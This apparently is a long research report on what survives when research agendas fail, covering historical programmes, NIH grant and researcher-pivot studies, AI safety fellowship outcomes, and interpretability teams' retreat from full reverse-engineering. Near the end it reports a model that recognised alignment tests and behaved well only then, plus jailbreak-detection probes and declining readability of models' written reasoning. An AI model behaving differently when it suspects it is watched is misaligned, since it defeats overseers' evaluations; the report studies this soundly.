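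AlphaFold would probably have succeeded without the initiative, which had contributed only a few per cent of the roughly 170,000 structures in the archive by then. Those few were unusually varied. John-Marc Chandonia and Steven Brenner calculated in 2006 that large structure-solving centres around the world, including the initiative's, had recently produced about half of all the structures that were the first in their family. But Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, and found that it still worked surprisingly well when they greatly reduced the size and variety of its training data. The archive as a whole was far more important, and ordinary laboratories had filled most of it because journals and funders required them to deposit their structures.

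### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre underground ring in Texas, where protons would collide at almost three times the design energy of its later European rival. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, the missing piece of their theory of particles, or something stranger. President Reagan approved the project in 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $10 billion, and Congress cancelled the project that October, after about $2 billion had been spent. The project had depended on a decade of political support, and it lost that support before anyone could test the physics.

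The physical remains are close to worthless. Contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel, but it fits no other machine, and the site's owners let it fill with water. Many of the laboratory's roughly 2,000 staff left physics.

The abandoned Superconducting Super Collider left behind an expensive hole in the ground, but also teams that had been designing its detectors, the huge instruments that record collisions. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and many of the American groups joined the two large detector projects there, bringing their designs and experience. Theorists had also spent ten years working out how a Higgs boson would appear in proton collisions, and those calculations were useful at any large proton collider. CERN's experiments found the particle in 2012.

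Little of this depended on the Texas project. CERN had been planning its collider since 1984, and the same physicists would probably have worked on it from the start if the United States had never begun its own. The Super Collider may even have left them worse off, since they lost several years.

### Publication, generality and need

The six cases only partly support the idea that a byproduct lasts if its makers publish it, the method is general, and another field needs it.

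| Byproduct | Published? | General? | Did anyone need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knot tables | Yes | Partly | Not outside mathematics for about a century | Lasting, but very late |
| Proof theory and the decision question | Yes | Yes | Logicians at once, computer scientists later | Lasting |
| Retrovirus methods | Mostly | Yes | AIDS researchers, within about ten years | Lasting, with a large benefit |
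| Fifth Generation software | Yes | Its makers hoped so | Few people | Little |
| Protein structures | Yes | No, each describes one protein | AI researchers, within 5 to 20 years | Lasting, but a small part of the archive |
| Collider detector designs | Partly | No | A rival project in the same field, within about a year | Absorbed into the rival |
| Collider tunnel | Not applicable | No | Nobody | Nothing |

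Publication looks important, but these cases can barely test whether it is, because almost every team published. The Fifth Generation software shows that publication alone is not enough. De Clercq's results on suramin come closest to a comparison, and they suggest that publication matters most when a team has just lost interest in its own work.

Generality does not explain much about which byproducts were used, either. The protein structures are individual facts and the detector designs were for a particular kind of machine, yet both found users. The Fifth Generation team deliberately aimed at a general framework and found few users. A very specific byproduct can be useful if it fits what someone is already building.

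Whether another field needed the byproduct explains the results best, but this test is partly circular, since people mostly discover that a field needed something by watching the field use it. A fairer test is whether, when the programme ended, outsiders were already working on a problem that the byproduct would help solve. They plainly were for the collider and the protein structures, and also for Hilbert's logic. In 1978 cancer geneticists wanted the retrovirus methods, even though nobody had heard of AIDS. Demand for Fifth Generation software was already falling. These five cases fit the fairer test, but the knot tables don't, because no other science had any use for a list of knots in 1885.

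The later user can also be in the same field. The collider's designs went to a direct competitor, and Hilbert's logic went first to other logicians. In most of the successful cases, an institution or a stubborn person also outlived the programme and looked after what it had made, as the Protein Data Bank, the NCI's laboratories and Bernays did. By contrast, the Fifth Generation's research institute closed, and its software lost its main supporters.

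The ranking changes if byproducts count only when they serve the programme's original purpose. By that standard the knot tables are worth nothing, because they did not help anyone understand atoms. The blood test for HIV saved many lives but did little for the NCI's aim of preventing cancer. The collider does better, since its people and designs helped to find the particle it was built to look for. Scheffler describes a meeting in 1978 at which Baltimore applied this standard to a proposed vaccine against hepatitis B, which can cause liver cancer. Baltimore said that even if the vaccine prevented every case in sub-Saharan Africa, it would not meet the NCI's mandate to deal with cancer in the United States. The vaccine became one of the world's most effective measures against cancer. The standard was too narrow for a public health agency, but it is fair for a funder concerned only with the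 risk from AI, and it makes most of the famous stories unpersuasive.

The delays in the table matter for the same reason. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, which Shah and colleagues find plausible, only byproducts that emerge as quickly as the fastest ones in the table would come in time.

A planner could have foreseen some of these uses. CERN was already planning its collider when construction began in Texas, and predicting the shapes of proteins was part of the Protein Structure Initiative's stated purpose. In 1964 nobody could have foreseen that AIDS researchers would use work on leukaemia viruses, although someone might have predicted that better methods for studying viruses would be useful against some future virus. No plan made in Thomson's time could reasonably have counted on a contribution to DNA research.

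### The programmes nobody remembers

All six cases are famous, most of them partly because of what came afterwards. Few people outside the history of physics would have heard of vortex atoms if work on knot theory had ended with Tait. Historians usually don't write about programmes that failed and left nothing behind, so a collection of well-known cases makes lasting byproducts look more common than they are.

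A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 research programmes fail and only 20 of them, or 2%, leave something famous behind. Historians write about 18 of those 20 and about 10 of the other 980, so 64% of the 28 histories describe a programme that left something famous behind. If the true rate were 20% and historians chose their subjects in the same way, the figure would be 96%. A sample of six histories would contain about four successes in the first case and nearly six in the second, a difference far too small to show whether the true rate is 2% or 20%.

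In the same decades as the vortex atom, Kragh writes, the mathematicians Arthur Cayley, James Sylvester and William Clifford tried to apply their own subjects to chemistry, and the chemist Benjamin Brodie proposed a "calculus of chemical operations". Their work was public and mathematically general, much like Tait's, but none of it established a substantial connection with chemistry, and hardly anyone now describes Brodie's work as an inspiring failure.

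Even here, a determined search would find a descendant. Sylvester took the mathematical term "graph" from chemists' diagrams of molecules, and Cayley's attempts to count possible molecules influenced later work on counting. This is a second bias in the same direction. A historian who can search 150 years of science for any connection will find that most programmes led to something, though the connection may have made little difference. People in successful fields also like colourful origin stories. Silver fairly calls the vortex atom "a magnificent failure", but Listing's less colourful work was in print twenty years before it.

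The same selection affects conclusions about why byproducts last. Almost every programme in the table published its results, but programmes that kept their results secret and then closed would be very hard to find. Their absence from the table could mean that secrecy destroys byproducts, or only that it hides them from historians. Distinguishing these explanations would require a list of programmes chosen without regard to fame, including published ones that left nothing.

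Some useful results also go unrecorded, which has the opposite effect. An earlier computing project run by Japan's trade ministry, on pattern recognition, had about ¥22 billion in funding over the 1970s. It improved the skills of individual companies but did not become famous. Historians rarely write about benefits spread in small amounts over many firms.

Large public programmes are somewhat safer evidence, because they leave records whether or not anything good comes of them. Historians would have written about the Super Collider and the Fifth Generation project anyway because of their size, and the byproducts of these two look weakest. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but they are a reason not to treat Tait or the NCI as typical. A fairer estimate would follow every project that a funder started in a given period, as systematic studies of citations, patents and careers try to do. Case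 histories are still the better source on how a particular byproduct survived, as with the visit that got De Clercq's results into print.

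## How well do knowledge, tools and people carry over to new problems?

Economists have tried to measure how often research stays useful beyond its original purpose. They start from nearly complete lists of grants and papers, most of them forgotten, rather than from famous programmes.

### Knowledge from medical research

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) looked for patents connected with 365,380 research grants, almost every one that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, usually owned by a university or hospital, but 30.8% produced research that a private-sector patent later cited. Counting only the grant-holders' own patents would have missed most of the commercial interest in their work.

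A grant's stated purpose made little difference to whether private patents cited its research. They cited research from 35% of the grants that targeted a disease and 30% of those that did not, and the rates were almost identical for research with and without human patients. In the historical cases, too, how general a byproduct was did little to explain who used it.

However, a citation is weak evidence that a company needed the research. Applicants cite papers partly to satisfy patent law, and a company might have made the same invention anyway. To find out what effect the funding had, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used a quirk in how NIH chooses what to fund.

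NIH has 27 institutes and centres, many of which cover one disease or part of the body. Separate committees judge grant applications, each covering a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, across many diseases. NIH turns a committee's scores into a ranking. Each institute then funds the applications assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out.

Applications just above and just below an institute's funding cutoff are about equally good, so luck largely decides which get funded. Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff and grouped them into areas by disease and scientific topic. If an area had six of these applications, they expected three to be funded, so five counted as a windfall and one as a shortfall. They then compared how many patents companies later obtained in each area. They also checked that a windfall in one year did not predict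 an area's funding in the year before or after, as it would have if some areas were simply more promising.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Because this count includes patents on closely related subjects that do not cite any NIH research, the increase should have been close to zero if public money had only replaced what companies would have spent themselves. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A comparison that uses all the differences in funding, not just those due to chance, gives a more precise estimate of 3.6, but promising areas may have attracted both more money and more patents.

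About half of the additional patents concerned a disease other than the one the grant was for, and the evidence does not support a more exact figure. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the $10 million produced 1.4 patents on the intended disease and 2.2 on others. They estimated these figures separately from the total of 2.7, so the two do not add up to it. The share of patents on other diseases is 61% by these figures and 46% by the comparison that uses all the differences in funding.

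Half of the results fell outside the disease the research was funded to address, which is a large share. If results had scattered at random among more than twenty institutes, the share would have been far more than half. The knowledge was useful for other problems, mostly within medicine, but it was still much more useful for the intended disease.

These grants had not necessarily failed. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a study of cell division in frog embryos, funded by the cancer institute, which might also help people who study ageing. Such a study can be useful to both groups because its findings are true. The data do not separate out the grants whose hypothesis proved false, and those grants probably produced less that others could use. A funder therefore cannot conclude from these data that an agenda keeps half its value when its main hypothesis fails.

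Patent counts also omit the people a grant trained, the methods nobody patented, and the dead ends other researchers avoided. Li, Azoulay and Sampat counted only direct citations, so they missed research that influenced a paper a patent later cited. Most patents are also worth little. The extra $10 million produced only 0.08 patents on drugs that had reached late-stage trials or approval, or about one per $130 million.

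The process was also slow. Only a fifth of grants from 1980 to 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. The rate for grants from the early 1990s was on course to be almost twice as high.

### Researchers who change direction

A pivot is a move by a researcher or team from one line of work to another. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), measure its size by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those that the same author's papers cited over the previous three years. If **a** lists how often the new paper cites each journal and **b** does the same for the earlier papers, the size of the pivot is

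1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if it cites none of them. If an author has always cited two journals equally often, and the next paper cites one of these and one new journal equally often, the pivot is 0.5. Among researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020, one who had already worked on coronaviruses had a pivot of 0.18, one who had studied other viruses had 0.51, and one who had modelled crime had 0.95.

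Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into twenty equal groups by the size of the pivot. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), the working paper behind the article, reports that 7.4% of papers in the group with the smallest pivots were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest.

Weaker researchers may move more often, but that could explain only part of this gap. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers, the gap was still 3.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the original 5.2. The pattern holds in 93% of fields and has grown stronger over five decades. It also appears among preprints, papers released before a journal accepts them. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots reached publication within five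 years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest.

Hill and colleagues think lost expertise is a better explanation for the penalty than readers paying less attention to newcomers. When they looked at researchers who published several papers in the same journal, where the audience is roughly constant, the penalty was about a quarter smaller but did not disappear. Papers that follow a large pivot tend to combine ideas in unusual ways, but they lack the grounding in a field's standard combinations that most high-impact papers have.

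Strong demand for a subject helps researchers who move into it, but it may not offset the penalty for moving far from their earlier work. COVID-19 papers appeared in more influential journals than other papers from 2020, and their authors had moved unusually far. But the 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest moves appeared, on average, in less influential journals than papers on other subjects whose authors had made average or small moves.

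Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise the one review of the working paper obtained by The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the findings but was concerned that the paper said too little about the benefits of pivoting, that the rewards might come at a different time, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that fields might be a better basis for the measure than journals.

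Hill and colleagues address some of this in the published article. The penalty remained when they used 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals, and when they counted citations over two, five or ten years. Changes in what journals prefer cannot explain all of the penalty, because inventors face a similar one with their patents.

The concern about benefits is harder to answer because the penalty is measured one paper at a time, which leaves out what a field gains when a newcomer brings in a method that others then use. The penalty also captures little of the newcomer's later work, because the measure looks back only three years and a person who stays in the new area soon counts as someone who has not moved. Hill and colleagues leave open whether a researcher whose first attempt in a new area goes badly should continue or go back.

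The measure is also less reliable in computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database treats each year's proceedings as a new journal, so researchers can appear to have pivoted when they have not. In some fields, bigger pivots went with more impact, and the three largest of these fields were all small branches of computing. The larger branches of computing showed the usual penalty. Many alignment researchers also publish on forums, and a study of journal citations would mostly miss that work.

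People face the penalty even at the start of their careers, so expertise built up over a long career cannot fully explain it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a PhD in a different subject from their earlier one are less likely to get in. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new subject seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission. That evidence is only suggestive, since stronger applicants may get such letters more easily, but it fits the idea that newcomers do better when someone in the new field can vouch for them.

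### When earlier findings prove unreliable

Most researchers who change direction do so by choice, but the failure of a main hypothesis forces them to change. The closest large-scale match to this forced change is a test that Hill and colleagues ran on retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of errors or misconduct. When a paper is retracted, everyone who was building on it learns that its findings may be wrong.

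The study started with 13,455 retracted papers and identified researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction. It excluded the papers' authors, whose reputations a retraction damages directly. The comparison group was researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and the two groups were matched on how much they had published. The study then compared how each group's work changed from the four years before the retraction to the four years after it.

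Hill and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller scale in psychology. In 2015 a large project tried to replicate 100 findings that three journals had published in 2008, and 64 of them did not replicate. Hill's team studied researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the 64.

| Researchers who had | Number | Change in pivot size | Change in chance of a high-impact paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 points |
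| Cited a retracted paper at least twice | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 points |
| Repeatedly cited a psychology finding that failed to replicate | 843 | +0.014 | −1.5 points |

All the changes are relative to the comparison group. Researchers who had relied more heavily on a retracted paper moved further and lost more impact, as one would expect if the retraction was the cause. Both changes also began in the year of the retraction.

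It is less clear that the move itself caused the loss. If the whole loss came from moving further, the figures for people who had cited a retracted paper at least twice would imply that a complete change of journals lowers the chance of a high-impact paper by 19 percentage points, when only 5% of papers are high-impact. The same calculation for the psychologists gives 112 points, which is impossible, although that estimate is very uncertain. In a large sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, a pivot larger by 0.037 was associated with a chance only about 0.15 points lower for the same researcher, roughly a fifth of the 0.7 points in the table. So either forced moves reduce that chance much more than voluntary ones, or most of the loss came from something else. For example, the researchers may have lost ideas they were relying on, or readers may have lost interest in the whole subject.

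For someone planning an agenda, the total loss matters more than its cause. The loss is fairly small, at 0.7 percentage points, or about a seventh of the average rate of 5%. This suggests that people whose work rested partly on a false finding kept most of their ability to produce influential research.

That is encouraging, but the test is mild. An increase of 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1 means most of these people barely changed direction, and citing a paper twice is a much smaller commitment than spending four years on its hypothesis. People at the centre of a failed agenda would probably lose more. On the other hand, retraction often involves a suspicion of misconduct, which an honest negative result does not. Citations also measure attention, so the test cannot show whether the later work helped with the researchers' original problem.

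### Where people trained in alignment work now

If residual value means helping to reduce the risk from AI, people's training counts only if they stay in the field or at least do something relevant. Most of the figures on this come from the training programmes themselves. The best-known programme is MATS, a fellowship of about 12 weeks that pairs participants with experienced AI safety researchers. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment announcement, the organisers say that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. They had trained 446 fellows in four years.

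An older survey gives a similar but uncertain figure. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment or on methods for controlling AI. But only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left the field are probably less inclined to answer, so the true share is likely to be below 78%.

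The first months can be difficult even for people who stay. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports on fellows who had extra time to finish their research. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some related work and 17% had not found a job. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 18 people. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded.

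The most recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 responses but is harder to interpret. An analysis of the MATS data puts 94% of respondents from the latest group at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap. The written conclusions also give a lower figure for safety organisations than the table. Respondents' views of how the programme helped them are more useful: 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill can help a person with a new problem, but a stronger CV may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets a job, in which case the field gains little.

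*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is more independent, since its compiler did not run any of the nine programmes it covers. It follows more than 600 alumni through their LinkedIn profiles, which leaves out anyone who does not list the fellowship. The compiler used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who works in AI safety, and describes the results as a rough guide. The compiler estimates that about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. If those people speed up the development of dangerous systems, their training could have negative residual value.

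These sources support only the claim that many people who enter alignment through these programmes stay in it for at least a few years. They do not separate people whose first agenda failed from people whose agenda is still going, or show what the alumni would have done without the training. Moving from one alignment agenda to another may be a smaller change than most of the pivots that Hill and colleagues studied, but nobody seems to have measured it.

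### Materials that others can reuse

A laboratory that discovers something about a particular line of cells often keeps the cells in its own freezer. Other laboratories can then build on the discovery only if the owner agrees to send samples and has labelled them correctly. Mislabelling was a serious problem in the twentieth century because HeLa cells, a fast-growing line of human cancer cells, had contaminated many other cultures unnoticed. Biological resource centres address both problems by storing materials, checking their identity, and supplying them to any qualified laboratory.

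Papers whose materials are held in a resource centre receive more citations than similar papers, but this might be only because the centres are good at choosing important materials. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern tested this in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011) by studying several whole collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, a large resource centre, years after the original research. The collections moved for reasons such as a change of funding or a scientist's new job, which had little to do with the importance of any single cell line. Furman and Stern compared citations of the associated papers before and after the move with those of similar papers whose materials had not moved. Citations rose by more than half after the materials became available from the centre.

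The discoveries were the same before and after, so the increase came from easier and more reliable access. This is stronger evidence than the historical cases provide that a byproduct's value depends on who looks after it. But the evidence comes from materials that someone already thought worth collecting, and a resource centre cannot make a useless dataset useful. Frozen cells also stay usable for decades, unlike most things in AI.

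### How long tools and tests last in AI

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes them. Researchers released GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, in 2018, and models passed its estimate of human performance about a year later. SuperGLUE, a harder replacement from 2019, lasted less than two years. A safety team that makes a benchmark should therefore expect it to saturate soon, perhaps before the team knows whether its main hypothesis has failed.

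A saturated benchmark can still be useful for other purposes. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, remained a standard source of training data long after models could sort its pictures as accurately as people. A saturated safety test can still serve as a routine check on new models, for example to catch one that complies with a dangerous request that every current model refuses. This works only if the new model has not learned the test questions during training, which is hard to guarantee once the questions are public.

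The main idea behind a piece of software can outlast most uses of its code. Researchers in Montreal began writing Theano, one of the first widely used programs for building neural networks, in 2007. They stopped major development ten years later, when large companies were offering strong alternatives, though a group of statisticians kept a version going for their own work. Theano's main idea was to describe a calculation as a graph from which a computer can work out the derivatives automatically, and by 2017 this was standard in competing programs.

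AI agents have since made large programs much cheaper to replace. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, took 11 days to translate the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into a different programming language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. The engineer who led the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

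Both projects started from a program that already worked. The agents could read the old code to learn what the new code should do, and engineers could compare the behaviour of the two versions. The projects show that translating software now takes little effort. They are weaker evidence about inventing a tool, because somebody first has to decide what it should do.

Models are much less reliable at deciding which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, the test by Baig, Joren and Benton, the best model agreed with experts on 60% of only 92 pairs of proposals. A model that guessed at random would do that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs,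 a score slightly below 50% does not mean that a model prefers bad proposals. But the results don't show this kind of judgement improving along with the ability to write code.

### Code, data, concepts and judgement

Nobody has measured how AI agents change the residual value of safety research. We infer from the evidence on rewriting and judgement that code is probably losing value relative to concepts, data that took human work to make, and people who can tell which problems matter.

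A byproduct is worth no more to its next user than the cost of replacing it, including the cost of the delay. Suppose the lie-detector company spent $200,000 on its software for recording activations. If another team's agents could write an equivalent in a week for $2,000, the software saves that team at most $2,000 and a week's wait, however good it is. But if an expert took five minutes to label each of the company's 20,000 conversations, replacing those labels would take almost 1,700 hours, or about $170,000 at $100 an hour. The labels will stay expensive to replace until a model can be trusted to do the work.

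Data made by a method that AI agents can repeat is as replaceable as code. If a model generated and labelled a dataset of conversations, another team can produce its own. Datasets are more durable if they depend on expert judgement or on something that no longer exists. For instance, once a developer has withdrawn a model, nobody outside the company can collect new records of how it behaved. Even this data is valuable only if someone uses it, so the cost of replacing it is only an upper limit on its value.

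Old code can also become more useful when it is easy to rewrite. A tool built for one type of network used to become obsolete when developers switched to another. If agents can adapt it in a few days, more of its design carries over. The valuable parts are then the explanation of what the tool does and the tests that show whether a new version works, since agents can use them to work out what to build.

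There is the least evidence on whether concepts carry over, because patents and papers seldom cite the source of a distinction such as the one between error, flattery and deceit. The argument that concepts do carry over relies mainly on famous successes, like Theano's computational graph and the logic that came out of Hilbert's programme.

The case for human judgement is stronger but may be temporary. On *TASTE*'s comparisons, experienced researchers still agree with one another more often than any model agrees with them. But models already beat experts at the narrower kind of judgement in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, where each experiment quickly produces a score. If people have mainly learned to tune systems against a score, their training may therefore lose value along with the code. Models do not yet match people who have learned to recognise a badly posed question, but the research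 on pivots suggests that much of this skill depends on knowing a particular field. An expert on how models represent lies might be good at judging a proposal about monitoring but no better than a newcomer at judging one about international treaties.

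## What survived when interpretability teams moved away from full reverse-engineering?

Two of the best-known interpretability teams in AI safety have recently set aside their main goal of full reverse-engineering, so we can see which of their byproducts people still use. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025, and Anthropic's announced a similar one a year later.

### The original bet

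In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared the goal of mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps help people anticipate problems in models that did not exist yet (quoted at length in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's long-term agenda as an effort to decompose networks into interpretable components and explain how the components interact. The central bet is therefore that a network consists of pieces people can understand and that the interactions between those pieces account for what it does.

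Neurons are the obvious pieces to try. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number and "fires" when that number is large. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made specific, testable claims about such pieces in *Zoom In* (2020). But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

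Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from its leading explanation, superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is then a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but when n is in the thousands, it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps do little harm because only a few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text. If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to find these directions to break the network into pieces they can understand.

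### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for those directions. It was the field's main tool from 2023 to 2025. Researchers usually build one for a single layer of a model:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activations, x, at each word or part of a word. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, x is a list of 3,584 numbers.
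2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list of "latents", about 131,000 of them in some of Google DeepMind's SAEs, and sets nearly all of them to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x. Each latent has its own fixed direction, and the rebuilt version, x̂, is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make x̂ close to x with few active latents. In one common version it minimises |x − x̂|² + λL, where L is the number of latents above zero and λ is the penalty for each.
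5. A language model reads passages on which a latent fired and proposes a description, such as "question marks". It then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages, and the researchers score the prediction.

Teams hoped that each latent would match one concept the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check against, so they mostly measured how close the reconstruction x̂ came to x for a given number of active latents. Perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant. The scores for descriptions of latents can also mislead. Google DeepMind's researchers describe an extreme case in which the average score would be excellent even though most latents each detect one particular pair of words and a few uninterpretable ones account for everything else.

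### What Google DeepMind tested

In early 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and study their basic science. That year it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) then tested whether SAEs were useful for a task that people would want done even if they didn't care about interpretability.

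The task was to detect prompts from users who intend harm, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other sources. These included jailbreaks the detectors had not seen and some harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

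The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The lie-detector company's detectors could be such probes. The SAE version worked the same way but could use only a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE version to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

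The linear probe turned out to generalize better than the SAE probes. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE probe needed more than a single latent to fit the training data, and even with about 20 it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs were also losing relevant information, since a linear probe that read the SAE's reconstruction (x̂) instead of the original activation (x) scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts with the original Gemma Scope SAEs.

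This is good evidence against using SAEs to detect harmful intent, but much weaker evidence against the original bet. Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations. The SAEs might have missed the right concepts. They were also no longer sure that even a perfect SAE would have won, because "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

They did not think the result was enough on its own to change course, but other groups were reporting similar disappointments, including one with probes for deceptive behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with strong baselines on many datasets and found no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a better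 simple method. Anthropic researchers did find a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse.

### Why the two teams changed course

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority after these results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), replacing the goal of complete reverse-engineering with work on specific safety problems. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the problem it hopes to solve on future ones. By July 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already given up hope of full reverse-engineering, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview that month.

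Both teams gave a mixture of reasons:

| Reason | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The method failed | SAEs lost to simpler tools on several tasks, and their reconstruction error showed no sign of going away | A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult |
| It was too slow | Progress was disappointing, and the team wants work to pay off within about ten years, with most weight on the next two to five | The team favours work likely to help at once or within 6 to 18 months |
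| More urgent work appeared | New models behave in ways that matter for safety and that researchers can now study directly | Models do more reasoning without writing it down, and real incidents need investigation |

Google DeepMind's post contains the clearest statement that a method had disappointed, but the team wrote that it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment. It said the best argument for the change was how useful the new work seemed. The team wanted some ambitious work to continue as one bet among several.

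Lindsey puts more weight on urgent work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that people can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings weaken the main assumption behind chain-of-thought monitoring and make tools that read activations more valuable. Interpretability's byproducts gained a new use partly because another agenda was in trouble, and a research portfolio should provide this kind of protection.

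Neither team had shown that the bet was false. SAEs are one way to look for understandable pieces, and their weaknesses don't show that other ways would fail. "Too slow" is a judgement about the time available, so someone who expected powerful AI in 2050 could accept all of the evidence and carry on. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents were still working on reverse-engineering at the end of 2025, well above the same review's estimate for pragmatic interpretability.

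### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach was work by Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

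*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how researchers took the difference between a model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user". The result was a steering vector, a direction they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model ran. When they subtracted it, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it, although people had hoped they would find cleaner directions.

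The audit showed that the reassuring 0% was wrong, which is a practical result for a method that needed very little understanding of the model. The 8% is an inexact measure of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave outside a test, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and Google DeepMind warns that such an intervention can have side effects that look like the behaviour under study.

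### What people still use

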